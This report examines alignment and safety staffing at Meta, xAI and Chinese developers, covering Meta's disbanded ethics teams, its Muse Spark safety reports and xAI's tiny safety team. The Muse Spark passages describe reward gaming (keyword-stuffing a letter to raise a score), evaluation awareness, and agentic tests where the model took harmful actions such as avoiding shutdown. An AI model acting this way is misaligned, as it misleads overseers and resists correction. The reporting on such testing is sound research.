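# Alignment and safety staffing at Meta, xAI and Chinese frontier AI developers

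## What counts as dedicated alignment staff

AI alignment is work on making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. The companies that train the most capable models employ some people to do this, and many more to make the models stronger or turn them into products. Outsiders who want to know how seriously a company takes alignment tend to start by asking how many people there work mainly on it. For Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers, nobody outside the companies can answer with any confidence, and no regular count from any of them has come to light.

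The American labs that talk most about safety are hardly more open. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for staff figures, and the labs declined to give any, according to her column, which Mint ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. xAI did not answer her emails. Her inquiry did not cover Meta or any Chinese company, so the claim that no regular public count exists for those developers rests only on the failure to find one, and a single overlooked document could disprove it.

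### Four kinds of work

Much of the trouble lies in the word "safety", which companies and journalists apply to at least four different jobs.

Alignment is the narrowest of them. For example, an alignment researcher might notice that a coding model has learnt to rewrite failing tests instead of repairing the faulty program. The researcher then changes the training so that the model repairs the program even when nobody is likely to check. Dedicated alignment staff are those whose main job is alignment research or engineering. An engineer who spends one afternoon a week on alignment does not count.

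Frontier safety means testing for and guarding against severe harms from the most capable models. These harms include help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop what a system does. Before a release, a tester might pose as a criminal, ask the model for help breaking into a hospital's network, and record how far it gets.

The line between frontier safety and alignment work is blurred. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, roughly separates the two. It puts loss-of-control risk assessment in a chapter on assessing risk, and puts specifying a system's purpose and verifying that it works as specified in a chapter on building trustworthy systems. In practice, the person who catches a model deceiving its testers may well also retrain it, and a small company has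 little reason to give the two tasks to different people.

Responsible AI covers fairness, privacy, transparency and social harm in AI products. Someone working in this field might check whether a photo-tagging feature makes more mistakes on people with dark skin than on people with light skin.

Trust and safety staff police what users post or generate on a platform, such as abuse, spam and child sexual abuse material. For example, a reviewer reads a post that a user has reported as defamatory and decides whether it stays up.

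Trust and safety is also the only kind of work here with regular official figures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to report at least every six months and to include information on their content moderation teams, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The platforms on the Commission's list include Facebook, Instagram and X, as well as ByteDance's TikTok and Alibaba's AliExpress. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, puts the team working on "safety and security" at around 40,000. It also lists the reviewers for Facebook and Instagram combined by official EU language, with 635 for German, 3 for Estonian and none for Irish. The entries add up to 7,932, about two thirds of them in Spanish or Portuguese, which Meta's teams cover globally. Social Media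 Today later reported that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the following report, and suggested that AI tools might be part of the reason.

These numbers are careful by the standards of this subject, but they describe content moderation. Neither the 40,000 nor the loss of some 1,800 moderators shows how many people at Meta work on alignment.

### One company, four headcounts

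A headcount needs a stated date and a stated definition of the team. A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees might have 4 alignment researchers, 20 frontier safety staff, 150 content moderators and 300 data labellers, who read the model's answers and rate the harmful ones so that the next version learns to avoid them. Its safety headcount could range from 4 to 474, depending on which of these groups the definition includes.

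| Who counts as safety staff | Safety headcount | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 4 | 0.4% |
| Alignment and frontier safety | 24 | 2.4% |
| The same, plus content moderators | 174 | 17.4% |
| The same, plus data labellers | 474 | 47.4% |

None of the four totals is false. A press officer could truthfully announce that almost half the company works on safety, and a disgruntled researcher could truthfully reply that four people do. (A responsible AI team, which the example leaves out, would make still more totals possible.)

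The case for including the labellers is stronger than it may seem, since their ratings are used to train the model to refuse. But labellers generally apply rules someone else wrote, and the company could double their number without adding anyone who studies whether the model behaves well when unobserved.

Safety headcount can also depend on whether a company employs its labellers directly. If the 300 labellers worked for an outside supplier, the company would have 700 employees and its broadest safety headcount would fall from 474 to 174, even though the same people were doing the same work. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found 27 open human-data roles at xAI in early March 2026 and took them as a sign that xAI prefers to keep labelling in-house. It found no dedicated labeller roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.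 A broad count would therefore make xAI's safety staffing look stronger relative to its rivals' for reasons that have little to do with safety.

Real counts differ in the same way. When the labs would not give Olson figures, she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people in safety-related work at the four labs, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count included people in security work, people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It probably also missed people, as Mint's text of the column concedes, because public profiles are only a rough guide to who works where.

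A narrower definition gives a much smaller count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the equivalent of 30 full-time staff in technical safety research at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, for a total of 45. Glass.ai's count of 373 includes 119 people at Anthropic, which leaves 254 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The two counts could agree only if 209 of those 254 people worked at xAI, which is very hard to believe. The companies will have hired some people between the two counts, but the different definitions probably explain most of the gap.

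Anthropic objected to its figure on different grounds. It told Olson that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. The objection concerns embedded staff, meaning safety workers placed in product or research teams instead of a team of their own. It has some merit. If 40 product engineers at the invented company each spent a quarter of their time on alignment, they would do the work of ten full-time people, more than twice what the four researchers do, and the count of dedicated staff would still be four. Every company discussed below could make the same objection, but an outsider cannot check it without numbers, and Anthropic declined to provide any.

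### The developers

Meta's main AI organisation is Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Alexandr Wang has led since mid-2025. NDTV's *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role* describes the Labs as a branch meant to unite all of Meta's AI research and product development. Nine months after Wang arrived, however, Meta was setting up a separate applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, with one team for internal tools and another to supply the models with data. Staff who shape how Meta's models behave may therefore sit outside the Labs, and a count of the Labs alone could miss them. In October 2026 a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said that work on safety, alignment and risk management was continuing at the Labs. His statement, as relayed by 전 (2026) in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*, did not include a staff figure.

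xAI makes the Grok chatbot. It launched in March 2023, bought the social network X two years later, and became a wholly owned subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). Its name has changed twice since. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates the first new name, SpaceXAI, to the month of the purchase. On 4 October 2026, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. When Virginia and Oregon sued over sexualised images from Grok, they named SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence as defendants, according to A News. The name xAI stands for the AI developer throughout what follows. The corporate history creates a trap for anyone counting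 staff, since a search for "safety" jobs under the parent company's name could also turn up people who keep rockets and factories safe, and X brings content moderators of its own.

The Chinese developers are two large internet groups and four younger, more specialised companies.

- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of models.
- ByteDance, which built TikTok, develops its models in a research division named Seed.
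- DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. It hopes to at least double the size of all its departments, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026), so any figure for its staff may age quickly.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up whose chatbot and models carry the name Kimi.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Semafor still used the old name in June 2026, and a search for its staff or papers needs both.
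- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes language models and video generators.

Alibaba and ByteDance, like Meta, run huge platforms that need moderators, so a broad definition of safety will inflate their totals far more than those of the four specialists.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

There are no official counts, so an estimate has to draw on scattered sources, several of which may repeat information from the same person. A source is independent if its information does not come from another source already in the count. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) and the column in Mint are the same piece under two headlines, so Glass.ai's figure of 373 has one source. Likewise, Gold (2026) first reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta had parted with the specialists it had hired from an AI safety start-up, and 전 relayed the news in Korean the next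 day.

The number of articles can also mislead in the other direction. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats complaints that two former xAI employees made to The Verge and adds no other accounts. The Verge's article contains both employees' accounts, which may be independent of each other.

Eight kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has a typical weakness.

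- Press reports of reorganisations can date the opening or closing of a team, but they often rely on unnamed staff and seldom follow where the members went.
- Company documents, such as safety frameworks (policies on which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them) and model cards (reports on a model's tests and limits), describe work without saying how many people do it.
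- Former employees have seen the teams from inside, but they may be anonymous, aggrieved or out of date, as with the report that xAI's safety team had two or three people.
- Court filings carry penalties for lying, yet a complaint gives one side's allegations and deals with the harm in dispute, which is rarely alignment.
- Pledges and government rules show what a company has promised or must do, and the Chinese ones use a word, anquan, that means both "safety" and "security".
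- Job postings show vacancies and not current staff, and one posting may lead to ten hires or to none, as Denain and Hutcheson caution.
- Research papers name real people, but author lists mix employees with interns and university partners, and leave out staff who do not publish.
- Outside ratings put companies on a common scale, but the raters depend largely on what companies disclose, so a low score can reflect secrecy as easily as an empty office.

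## Reported reorganisations at Meta from 2018 to 2023

In 2018 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) set up two small central teams to look for harm in its products. Responsible Innovation advised designers on the ethics of new features until Meta broke it up in September 2022. Responsible AI, which started under another name, mostly measured bias in algorithms until Meta split it up in November 2023.

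Meta's Responsible AI team did very little that would count as alignment, but some journalists took its end as a retreat from AI safety. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*, for example, counted the team among Meta's "internal AI safety teams". The news reports left out most of the information needed to judge whether safety work shrank.

### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design, established the team in 2018, according to her profile on a company site (Facebook, *Margaret Stewart*). In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a general practitioner who catches problems early and refers patients to specialists. Product teams came to Stewart's staff while still designing a feature, either for office hours or for a longer "Foresight Workshop". Together they worked out which of ten "dimensions", such as privacy,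 fairness, voice and well-being, mattered most for the feature, and brought in the teams that specialised in them.

Stewart did not say her team could stop a launch. Other teams, including privacy and safety, reviewed products before release. The team could still give pointed advice. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that her staff told Facebook Dating not to include a race filter.

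The Journal broke the news on 8 September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, put its size at around two dozen, including engineers and ethics experts. CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* gave around 20, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* wrote of "dozens". All three were relaying the Journal's report, so the differences probably come from loose paraphrase rather than separate counts.

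Meta told the Journal that most members would move to other roles, though it did not guarantee everyone a job. Its spokesman Eric Porterfield told CNET that the "overwhelming majority" of former members were continuing this kind of work elsewhere at Meta, and that more people were doing it inside product teams than two years before.

Porterfield's comparison leaves out the central team. Suppose that in 2020 ten people did such work in product teams and 24 did it in the central team, and that after the break-up 20 people did it in product teams. His claim would be true, but the total would have fallen from 34 to 20. He did not give the real number for either period.

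Meta's stated reason was that it preferred separate teams for specific issues to one general team. It was also cutting costs, which may also have played a part. Taylor noted that Mark Zuckerberg had said in July, after the company's first fall in revenue since going public, that teams would shrink.

### Responsible AI and its size

Hao (2021) gives the longest account of the Responsible AI team in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, which draws on interviews with executives and current and former employees, many of them anonymous. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The team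 began that April with five people and called itself the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL.

In 2020 SAIL merged with a team working on data privacy to form Responsible AI. Facebook (2021) said in March of that year that the team was created "several years ago", which fits only if the team's history includes SAIL.

The only headcounts found for the merged team come from an October 2023 Business Insider article. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary written partly with AI tools, gave them as 30 people in 2020, nearly 40 at the peak and an estimated 25 after cuts. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team* cited the same article in stating that headcount had halved. A fall from 40 to 25 is a little over a third, so at least one of the two summaries is imprecise. The estimate of 25 is rough, and neither summary defines who belonged to the team.

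The fall had more than one possible cause. In June 2022, Meta distributed its central AI organisation among its product groups and moved Responsible AI into a team called Social Impact (Meta, 2022). That team built tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Jerome Pesenti, the head of the AI organisation, left the same month. Benzinga reported that staff reductions followed the move, and TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* reported that Meta had laid off some members earlier in 2023. Others may have resigned or transferred, but no published figure separates the layoffs from these other departures.

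### What the team worked on

In January 2023, Meta reviewed its Responsible AI work from the previous year in a post co-written by the team's director, Esteban Arcaute (Meta, 2023). Most of the projects dealt with fairness, training and test data, privacy or transparency.

- Meta prepared a successor to Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos. Researchers use the videos to check whether vision and audio models work equally well across ages, genders and skin tones.
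- It released two datasets for measuring bias in language models, with wider coverage of terms for gender identity, age, race and disability.
- It began a study of whether Instagram treats people of different races differently. Volunteers stated their race, and encryption split each answer among several organisations so that none of them, Meta included, could read it.
- It looked for recommendations that pair harmless topics in a degrading way, such as an insulting association between an ethnic group and an everyday object or activity.
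- It prototyped "system cards", which here meant plain explanations of how an AI system works. The team later published more than 20 of them on the recommendation systems of Facebook and Instagram, according to Benzinga.

The review also covered the Variance Reduction System, the item in the post closest to alignment. Meta built it as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts. The software regularly compares the age, gender and estimated race of the people who have seen an advert with those of the people the advertiser meant to reach. If the two groups differ too much, it changes who sees the advert next. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to meet a set target.

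Automatically correcting a model's output to give housing adverts a fair audience is alignment only in the loose sense of making an AI system pursue its developers' goals. That sense is broad enough to include a good spam filter. Meta's account does not discuss whether the software might behave differently when unobserved.

Facebook did have a problem that looked more like an alignment problem. Engineers trained its post-ranking models to maximise engagement, meaning clicks, comments and shares, and the models learned to favour divisive material because people react to it. A former AI researcher told Hao that his team had run "study after study" confirming that such models increase polarisation. It is arguable whether this was misalignment, since the models did what Facebook had trained them to do and executives kept the target after learning of the side effects. In any case, Facebook never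 gave Responsible AI a mandate to work on recommendation systems in ways that might limit misinformation.

The January review is an imperfect guide to the team. It also credits civil rights, policy, research and product staff, so some of the projects were only partly the team's. It could also omit unpublished work. One or two members may have studied alignment without writing about it, though no evidence of such work has turned up.

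### How much authority it had

A former leader in Facebook's AI organisation, who attended some of SAIL's first meetings, told Hao that early members hoped the team would first write guidelines for product teams and eventually become a central hub that evaluated AI projects and stopped those that broke the guidelines.

The team got a larger budget and a narrower job. Former employees said they struggled to win money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow. In September 2018, three weeks after Donald Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made AI bias Quiñonero's top priority. Facebook disputed that it pursued this work to protect growth or to get ahead of regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had set up the team because it was the right thing to do.

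The team's main product was Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups of users, such as a speech recogniser's accuracy for different accents. As of March 2021, Facebook did not require any of the teams behind its news feed, adverts or other products to use it. Facebook also did not enforce the guidelines on which definition of fairness to use, and it still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth.

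Somebody at Facebook could block a model, however. A former researcher told Hao that the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a vice president, had stopped a detector of medical misinformation that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Kaplan's staff wanted such models to affect conservatives no more than liberals. The Responsible AI team's own guidelines took the opposite view, that a model should flag more posts from whichever side spreads more misinformation. (A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such interventions, and many of them came before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow.)

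Hao's evidence on authority is detailed, but she does not identify most of her anonymous witnesses as members of the team, and her account stops more than two and a half years before the split. For the later period there are only fragments of Business Insider's reporting. Benzinga relayed complaints of "competing interests and competing for resources" and one insider's description of the new task as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti dated this turn towards compliance to 2022 and called it "reasonable", though he acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it.

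The turn to compliance was probably a demotion for anyone who had joined to study the effects of algorithms on society. It may also have given the remaining work more force, because a settlement with the Department of Justice is harder for a product manager to ignore than an optional fairness test. We found no former member who describes the team as able to stop a launch at any date.

### The split of November 2023

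On 18 November 2023, The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was splitting up the team. Most members would move to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February, and the others to its AI infrastructure unit. No copy of the post has become public, so later articles rely on The Information's account of it.

Reuters published a summary before Meta had commented. The Decoder's *Meta's responsible AI team disbanded to strengthen generative AI and infrastructure units* included a response from Meta spokesman Jon Carvill. He confirmed that the majority of the team would be in the generative AI unit and said they would continue to support responsible AI efforts across the company. He said the changes would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". In The Decoder's account, he did not say how many people made up the majority or how much of their time would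 go to that support, and he made no separate promise about the people moving to infrastructure.

If Business Insider's estimate of 25 people still held in November, "most" means that at least 13 went to generative AI and at most 12 to infrastructure. None of these articles describes job losses in the split. The better-documented loss of staff came earlier, and by October the team was already about 15 people below its peak.

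Reuters wrote that Meta was "breaking up" its Responsible AI team, while Zee Business used a milder headline, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*. Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader who saw only "breaking up" could easily have mistakenly assumed that the staff had lost their jobs.

### Did safety work shrink?

To conclude that dissolving a team reduced safety work, an outsider would need to know how many of its members stayed at the company, how much of their time they still spent on their old work, and whether anyone could stop an unsafe launch before and after the change. Published reports give only part of this information for either team.

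| What an outsider would need to know | Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Responsible AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size before the break-up | About two dozen | About 25, a single-source estimate |
| People who stayed at Meta | "Most", with no exact count | No count; reports mention only transfers |
| Share of their time on the old work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to stop a launch before | None described | None described; fairness tests optional in 2021 |
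| Power to stop a launch after | Unknown | Unknown |

The share of time staff spend on the work matters as much as the number of staff. If all 25 members of Responsible AI stayed but spent only a fifth of their time on their old work, Meta kept the equivalent of five full-time staff. Carvill's statement is consistent with that, and also with all 25 continuing their old work full-time.

There are reasons to suspect the worse one. Staff who join a product group take on its deadlines, and Facebook had a record of rewarding product teams for growth. The company had also claimed before that work continued elsewhere. When Hao asked in 2021 who was studying how content ranking spreads misinformation, a spokesperson said the work was divided among many teams. Hao then obtained a full list of Facebook's initiatives against misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, and found that no team had a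 mandate to change the recommendation systems for that purpose. Schroepfer had told her that a central team is "still needed" after product teams take on more of the work, because someone has to keep up with the latest research.

Meta's answer in both years was, in essence, that such staff do more good when they work close to the products. Responsible AI's weak position gives this some support, since a central team whose tests are optional can be broken up without losing much influence. Michael Bennett, who leads work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, gave TechTarget several possible explanations. The team might have needed to contribute more to revenue, or Meta might have been moving its members so that they could continue the same work elsewhere. Meta might also have expected new AI laws to make compliance more pressing than advice from its own ethics staff. Bennett was reasoning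 from outside the company, and nothing published since has settled the question.

Meta very probably lost some independence and coordination when it gave up the two central teams. It is plausible but unproven that its staff also spent fewer hours on responsible AI.

The evidence about alignment staff is even weaker. Meta could have ended every project in the January 2023 review without losing any alignment researchers, and no report from these years includes the number it employed. The split may have moved a few people closer to alignment, if they went from measuring bias in adverts to shaping how a chatbot behaves. No journalist appears to have tracked what individual members did in their new jobs.

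## Meta's own documents and named safety posts since 2024

In April 2026 Meta began publishing long safety reports on its new Muse models, so outsiders can now name many of the people who test the models. The first report credits an alignment team and ends with a list of 119 contributors. Meta published nothing comparable about the two teams it broke up in 2022 and 2023. The reports do not include the number of people at Meta who work mainly on alignment.

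### Two safety frameworks

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy on severe risks from its most capable models. Meta's staff start from a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of biological weapons, then write threat scenarios describing who might cause it and what help they would need from a model. In version 1.1, Meta based its risk thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk.

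In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy objected that the policy covered only misuse by people and ignored catastrophes that AI agents might cause. It also complained that "uniquely" was unclear. If a rival's public model already gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus, then on a strict reading, a Meta model that gives the same advice enables nothing uniquely and so falls below the threshold.

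Meta's second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April 2026, largely meets both objections. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and its Muse reports treat loss of control as a third area of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The promise to stop development has become less prominent. In the corresponding sentence, Meta now promises to take the measures in an accompanying table, but this change does not by itself prove that the company has dropped the earlier promise.

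Adding loss of control to the risks it assesses gives Meta a reason to employ alignment researchers, though it doesn't determine how many. A company concerned only with misuse can manage with biologists and security specialists, but assessing loss of control also requires people who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

### Who decides on a release

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, about three weeks after Meta announced it. Its authors are an AI Security Team and the "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team". (MSL stands for Meta Superintelligence Labs, and red teaming means attacking your own model to find its weaknesses.) The second team's name suggests that frontier safety and alignment staff share a team. If so, even an official headcount for that team would combine the two.

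The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers on the model's risk level, working with Meta's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Staff tested versions of the model at intervals during training and again before broad release. Meta built the model's safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. It rated the model without safeguards as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, so the framework allowed a release only after the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

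On paper, a safety director with a say in the risk rating has more power than anyone described on the old Responsible AI team, whose fairness tests were optional. But the governance section does not explain what happens if the two decision-makers disagree. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the organisation that builds the models, so a director who wanted to delay a launch might have to persuade the executive waiting for it. The arrangement's one advantage is that the person who hears the director's warning can act on it.

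Meta has since published two more reports by the same teams. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version that uses several agents to work on a hard problem. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers an update that outside developers can build into their own products.

| | Muse Spark, 28 April | Contemplating, 3 June | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
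| Contact for the report | Summer Yue | Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue | Nathaniel Li |
| Decision-makers in the governance section | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | The same two posts | None named |

The table does not establish that Yue had left by July or that the director had lost influence, since more ordinary explanations are possible. Li led the governance work on the April report, which makes him a natural contact, and the July governance section is a single paragraph that relies on the framework for its account of oversight.

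The governance sections do not name the director. Yue is the obvious candidate, since she was the only contact for the April report and one of its six senior contributors, but the author list gives her no title. The director's title shows that Meta has made somebody responsible for alignment, but not how many people report to the director or how much of the job is spent on "risk" instead.

One weakly sourced report suggests that safety testing can delay a product at Meta. Tenten (2026), a vendor's blog, reported in September that Meta was rolling out Muse Spark 1.3 without its "max" reasoning mode, which Meta said would follow after more safety testing. The blog had to correct errors in its first version of the story. The delay could mean that the safety staff have the power to hold back a release, or that there are too few of them to finish on time.

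### The 119 names

The list in the April report consists of 16 core contributors, 50 other contributors, 42 people in mitigation teams, 5 in policy and 6 senior contributors. (The match with Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic is a coincidence, since Meta was only crediting people who helped with one report.)

Only the core contributors have individual roles next to their names. Six worked on adversarial robustness, the model's resistance to people and web pages that try to trick it into misbehaving. Four worked on cyber risks and three on chemical and biological risks. The other three have the roles closest to alignment. Cristina Menghini led on loss of control, and Miles Turpin and Felix Binder each led part of the work on the model's behaviour.

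Many of the 50 other contributors probably have a different main job. For example, six of them also co-wrote AIRS-Bench, a test of how well AI agents do machine-learning research, which Meta used to help judge whether Muse Spark could speed up AI development. Two of the six, Despoina Magka and Kelvin Niu, had earlier co-written a paper on how AI research agents perform in machine-learning competitions. They probably study or build such agents as their main job and helped with the safety report on the side.

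The list could also omit alignment researchers whose projects had nothing to do with the launch of Muse Spark. The number of dedicated alignment staff could be far below 119, but the list does not strictly set an upper limit.

Hypothetical shares of working time show how uncertain the staffing level is. If the 16 core contributors worked on safety full-time and the other 103 people gave it a tenth of their time, the list would represent about 26 full-time staff. If the 103 gave it half their time, the total would be about 68. Alignment would be only part of either total, since both cover all the safety work in the report.

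The list also can't show a trend, because Meta credited the same two teams in July without publishing a new list of contributors. The number of people involved could have changed substantially since April.

### Evidence of alignment work

The contents of the reports are better evidence that somebody at Meta does alignment research than the names are. In the April report, Meta describes a test its staff developed to find out whether a model acts against its own stated judgement. They give the model a task and record what it does. In a separate conversation, they show it the same task, ask what it should do, and compare its answer with what it did.

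In one case, a user asked for a heartfelt thank-you letter to a mentor and mentioned that a program would score it by counting words such as "guidance" and "grateful". Muse Spark stuffed the letter with those words. When the testers asked separately what it should do, it answered that it should write a sincere letter and not try to raise the score. Across about 1,200 test items, Meta found that 19.3% of the time the model misbehaved despite saying, when asked, that it shouldn't.

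This is clearly alignment work. If a model has learned what its developers want but does something else, the way they trained it may be at fault.

The April report also includes a finding from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Muse Spark had the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had seen, meaning that it often recognised when it was being tested. In Meta's own checks, the model voiced this suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. This weakens the other alignment results, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Meta's staff looked for such an effect in 20 evaluations and found it in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

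The July report suggests that someone tried to fix an alignment problem as well as measure it. The Agentic Misalignment test gives a model working as an agent the chance to do something harmful, for instance to avoid a shutdown. The original Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Meta tested alongside it took none. Meta reported a rate of 1.1% for Muse Spark 1.1.

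Such a large fall in ten weeks is unlikely to be an accident, but it may make the new model look safer than it is. By July, Meta's default setup for behaviour tests included production prompts and safeguards that the April tests had left out, which may explain part of the fall. The test is also public, so engineers could have trained the model to pass it without making it safer in situations the test does not cover.

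None of this shows how many people work on safety, because a few good researchers with plenty of computing power can fill a 157-page report, and a large team might publish nothing. Much of the testing is automated, with one AI model attacking another and a third grading the answers.

### Outside testers

Meta also relies on outsiders who would not appear in a count of its staff. For the June report, consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio helped with the biological and chemical work, from imagining threats and designing experiments to interpreting the results. For the April report, an outside team of human testers found a few ways around the model's safeguards, most of which Meta fixed in its Meta AI assistant before launch.

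Some testers worked more independently than others. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the security firm designed and ran itself, as part of a new collaboration with Meta. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes a test that the university's researchers built with the data company Scale AI and that Meta's scientists then ran on Muse Spark.

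In April, Meta reported results on a "third-party" benchmark called FORTRESS, which came from research teams at Scale AI, Wang's former company. Julian Michael, a FORTRESS co-author, is a senior contributor to Meta's report, and Yue has also published research with Scale. These links make the "third-party" label less reassuring, and using an outside benchmark does not mean that an outsider checked the result. Hiring people who write good safety tests is not improper, and a company that wants to catch its model misbehaving should probably do so.

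If consultants do much of the biological work, a low headcount would understate Meta's effort, as it would with outsourced labellers. But a consultant can leave when the contract ends, and has less chance than an employee to notice a problem halfway through training.

### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of the start-up Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and several of their colleagues in an attempt to add safety expertise quickly. The internal memo announcing the hires described keeping AI systems safe as "foundational". Meta parted with them about four months later, as Gold reported.

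The group's place in the company is unclear. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Li and Song were due to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at the Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who heads Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session* reports that all three were joining Fergus's lab. Both articles draw on the same Axios report, but the first is more specific. Neither mentions the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a count of only the people under that director could have missed Meta's most prominent safety hires that summer.

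Virtue AI sold compliance-tracking tools, guardrails that limit what a customer's AI system can do while it runs, and software that attacks the system to find weak points. These products are closer to security and frontier safety than to alignment. The departures were a loss to Meta's safety work, but they may have barely changed the number of people working mainly on alignment.

The reason for the split is also uncertain. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Semafor, and People Matters reports that he attributed this to different ways of working. That could mean a dispute over caution or an ordinary clash between a start-up and a very large company. Neither article gives the number of people who came in June or left in the autumn. A count of Meta's safety staff would presumably have included all of them in August but not in October.

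## What former employees say about the size of xAI's safety team

The press has reported two headcounts of xAI's safety team, neither from a named source. The team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 and about six at the end of that year. Both figures are very small for a company that trains frontier models. But neither is a count of alignment staff, and it is unclear who supplied the second.

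### The two figures

The first account appeared in the Washington Post in early February 2026. In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported, citing two people, that the AI safety team had consisted of "just two or three people" for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as a user building a cyberweapon with Grok. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of staff on similar teams.

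This is frontier safety work, so xAI might have had fewer than two dedicated alignment staff, or more than two if alignment researchers worked elsewhere in the company.

The comparison with rivals also depends on the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, which is fewer than "dozens" but still at least five times xAI's two or three.

The second figure comes from Korean coverage of an article about pornography on Grok, which The Information published on 25 June 2026. In the article, two former xAI employees estimated that adult content made up well over half of the traffic. The Korean newspaper Herald Business reported in its summary that the safety team had about six members in late 2025 and had shrunk since. Segye Ilbo's *머스크의 AI ‘그록’ 트래픽 절반 이상이 성인 콘텐츠…엔지니어 이탈도* gave the same number and added that the team's exact current size was not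 public.

The two Korean articles count as one source. Both contain the figure, so it was probably in the original article, though one newspaper could have copied the other. Herald Business attributes the traffic estimate to the two former employees but names no source for the headcount. The Information may have got the headcount from those two, from someone else or from its own earlier reporting. The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*, another summary of the same article, does not include the headcount.

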